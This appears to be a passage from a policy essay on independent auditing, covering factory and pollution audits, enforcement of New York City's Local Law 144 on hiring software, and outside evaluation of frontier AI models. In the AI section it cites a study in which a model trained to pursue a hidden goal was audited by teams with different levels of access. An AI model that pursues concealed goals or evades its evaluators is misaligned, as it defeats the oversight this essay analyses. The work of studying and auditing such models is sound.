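Companies also use private auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on matters such as working hours and child labour. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and when one of the auditors had audited the factory before. Teams with less experience or training also reported fewer, as did all-male teams.

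Nobody re-measured conditions at these factories, so a lower count could sometimes mean that there was less to find. For example, a supplier that pays for its own audit may have prepared for it more carefully. But the result on payment agrees with the experiment in Gujarat, where researchers did measure conditions a second time. The results on training and experience suggest that independence alone isn't enough, because an independent auditor can still miss a problem such as a locked fire exit.

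A returning auditor should be better at spotting what has changed at a site, but may also have become friendly with its managers. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors of complicated organisations may need assignments of more than a year, because learning how a client works is expensive. AI developers are probably in that category.

### How an audit under Local Law 144 works

New York City's Local Law 144 has the longest record of any law requiring AI audits. As in Gujarat's old system, employers choose and pay the auditors of their hiring software. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome. Employers must publish the yearly audit and give job candidates or employees certain notices about the software, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

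The main result of an audit is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply for a job. The tool passes 200 of the men, or 40%, and 120 of the women, or 30%. The impact ratio for women is

30% / 40% = 0.75.

US employment regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb. A lower ratio is a reason to investigate possible discrimination, but it doesn't prove it. This tool would have reached 0.8 if it had passed eight more women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

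The ratio is easy to calculate, but it does not show whether the rejected women were qualified or whether the tool can predict who will do the job well. The law also lets auditors leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on so few people could be misleading. *Null Compliance*, the study of 391 employers, reports that published audits omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason. Most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups, who may be among the people most in need of protection.

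### Why silence is not a violation

In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, students working on *Null Compliance* spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for its documents, as a determined job applicant might. The study found 18 employers with a posted audit and 13 with a notice telling applicants about the tool. Only 11 had both. Most employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to restaurants or warehouses.

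The researchers also wrote to the employers to ask whether they had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer can easily reach that conclusion, because it judges for itself how much influence its tool has. One company replied that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. An outsider could not distinguish this company from one that ignored the law, although it may have changed its practice more than any of the 18 that posted an audit.

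The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a related study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Another employer had published an audit with ratios below 0.8 and removed it before the students began their search, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

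An employer with a poor result can have a good financial reason to hide it. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.75 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff.

Auditors in Gujarat falsified results, but in New York the bigger problem seems to be that employers withhold them. Choosing auditors by lottery would do little about this, because employers could still keep an honest auditor's report in their files. Gujarat's new system had the same weakness. About 30% of factories filed no report, with no clear difference between the old and new systems, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest factories were especially likely not to file.

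The New York study recommends that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the score. It also suggests a common public repository for the reports. The city could go further and require auditors to file every report directly with it, so that employers could no longer read the result before deciding whether to disclose it.

### What the city missed

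The New York State Comptroller rechecked the city's work in a review covering July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these potential problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

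Both teams audited documents, and neither worked for the employers. The difference seems to come from care and expertise. DLA Piper reports that the city did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult its technology office. The 17 problems are only potential violations, and a full investigation might clear some of the companies. All 32 companies had published something, so the review can't show how many others used a covered tool and published nothing.

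The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and didn't have the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, because a department that rarely receives the complaints and overlooks problems in the audits would see little evidence however common non-compliance was. The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult technical experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the software. The demonstrations would be a step towards a practice audit.

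According to Timko and Schmidt, the city declined to find out why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. *Null Compliance* describes the department as having no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows it to.

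### New York in 2026

The city gave that reply before Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became head of the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division for complicated investigations. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement, including of algorithmic decision-making, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Law firms have some reason to emphasise the risk because they sell this kind of advice, but the department does have more staff.

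Levine also set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. That could help Local Law 144, which has been held back more by neglect than by a lack of legal powers. It is unclear how much of the department's new capacity will go to overseeing hiring software, because its priorities also include personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. A good test will be whether the department starts to question employers that have posted nothing.

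### Who tests frontier models, and what they may see

Frontier developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators, as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but not to hire any. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. A developer can skip the outside test in two main cases: when the model is as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The second exception is hard to do without while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers a reason to search less thoroughly.

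The small number of developers makes the problem worse. An audit firm in Gujarat that lost one client could look for another among hundreds of factories, but an evaluator that falls out with one frontier developer may lose much of its potential work and its access to some of the most important models. Reputation might reduce the problem, because a report is worth more to a developer if it comes from an evaluator that people trust. Duflo and colleagues think reputation can help in markets with only a few auditors, but note that it has not kept the quality of reports reliably high in the United States.

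An auditor's access matters as much as who selects the auditor. An evaluator who can only send a model questions will learn less than one who can also examine its training data and internal workings. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model did not. This is the result we would expect if access matters, but one team's failure is weak evidence because that team may have been unlucky.

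Developers can also limit what evaluators look at, as OpenAI did when it restricted METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face hack to one week in July. A company that chooses which period is audited may be able to avoid bad findings without falsifying data.

METR and Redwood did publish their own analysis, and under the Code of Practice, signatories are not to retaliate against independent evaluators who publish findings responsibly. New York's experience shows why the evaluator should have the right to publish. If the client decides, the public will mostly see the good results. An evaluator may have to leave out details that would help an attacker, but it could still publish its overall conclusion and send the full report to a regulator.

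Checks on the evaluators are the least developed part. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks, but nothing requires the Commission to select models at random or compare its results with an earlier evaluator's.

Back-checks would also be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where two colleges measuring the same pipe should get similar readings. Evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, because the answer depends partly on how skilfully they prompt it. A regulator could occasionally give evaluators a model in which another team had deliberately planted a flaw, as in the hidden-goal experiment. Because the regulator would know the flaw was there, it could judge, or even pay, evaluators by how often they found it.

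### Plans in California and Congress

In November 2026 California published recommendations that would reverse two central features of SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards instead of letting each company write its own, and companies would have to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models. The state could also order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its successors. Legislators have not yet turned these recommendations into law.

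Testing during development would be a substantial improvement, because an evaluator who started just before the public release would have been too late to prevent the 2026 break-ins.

California has passed Senate Bill 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A registry helps exclude obvious frauds, but auditors in Gujarat invented readings even though they were certified, rotated and at risk of losing their certificates. California's registry will probably do more if somebody also repeats a share of the tests and removes auditors who keep missing problems.

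In their Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support SB 53's approach but treat the law as a first step and want stronger checks on developers. They emphasise decisions the state has to make early, such as how much detail a safety framework needs and which incident reports to examine first. Their more cautious approach has an advantage, because if the state sets standards before anyone knows which tests work, developers may spend years passing the wrong ones, which would be means–ends decoupling on a large scale. But the state can require independent testing without specifying the content of every test, and the results would help it write better standards.

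The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would go further on access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Developers would neither choose nor pay these evaluators, who could see a model long before its release. The US nuclear regulator already stations inspectors at power plants this way.

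Government evaluators would still need someone to check their work. New York City officials didn't depend on employers for their pay either, but they found one problem where the state found 17. Evaluators who spend years in the same company may also grow less critical, as the returning supply-chain auditors seem to have done. The government could rotate evaluators between companies and have a second team repeat some of their tests.

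### Security, cost and the shortage of evaluators

Developers have a serious security objection. Every outsider who can copy a model's weights is another person from whom a criminal or foreign government could steal them. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and computers, so that the weights never leave the building. But the developer then controls the equipment and can see which tests the evaluators run. A second team could check that the model the developer later releases is the same one the evaluators tested.

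The fee for an evaluation is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. If a thorough evaluation cost $5 million, an invented but generous figure, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would take in that amount in about two hours. Delay is more expensive. Such a company takes in nearly $400 million a week and would lose some of that if it had to postpone an important model. Evaluators who start during training would cause less delay than those who first see the finished model.

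Cost matters much more for small companies. California's recommendations include baseline standards for all AI developers, and a start-up with $10 million in revenue could hardly afford a $1 million evaluation. The state could base the amount of testing on a model's capabilities and pay evaluators from a central pool, with larger developers contributing more. With a pool, evaluators would also not be paid directly by the companies they test.

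The shortage of experts is the hardest problem to solve, because the people who can evaluate a frontier model are the ones developers most want to hire. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another the California emergency office that receives developers' confidential risk assessments. One of its advisers is now at OpenAI. These moves show how small the field is, though they don't discredit the report. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if a lottery paired them.

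Better pay would help attract auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the new system than it needed, probably because the fee was higher than usual. But those auditors were already qualified, while training someone to evaluate a frontier model takes years. Until more evaluators are trained, a regulator might do better to have the existing ones thoroughly repeat a few randomly chosen tests than read every developer's report.
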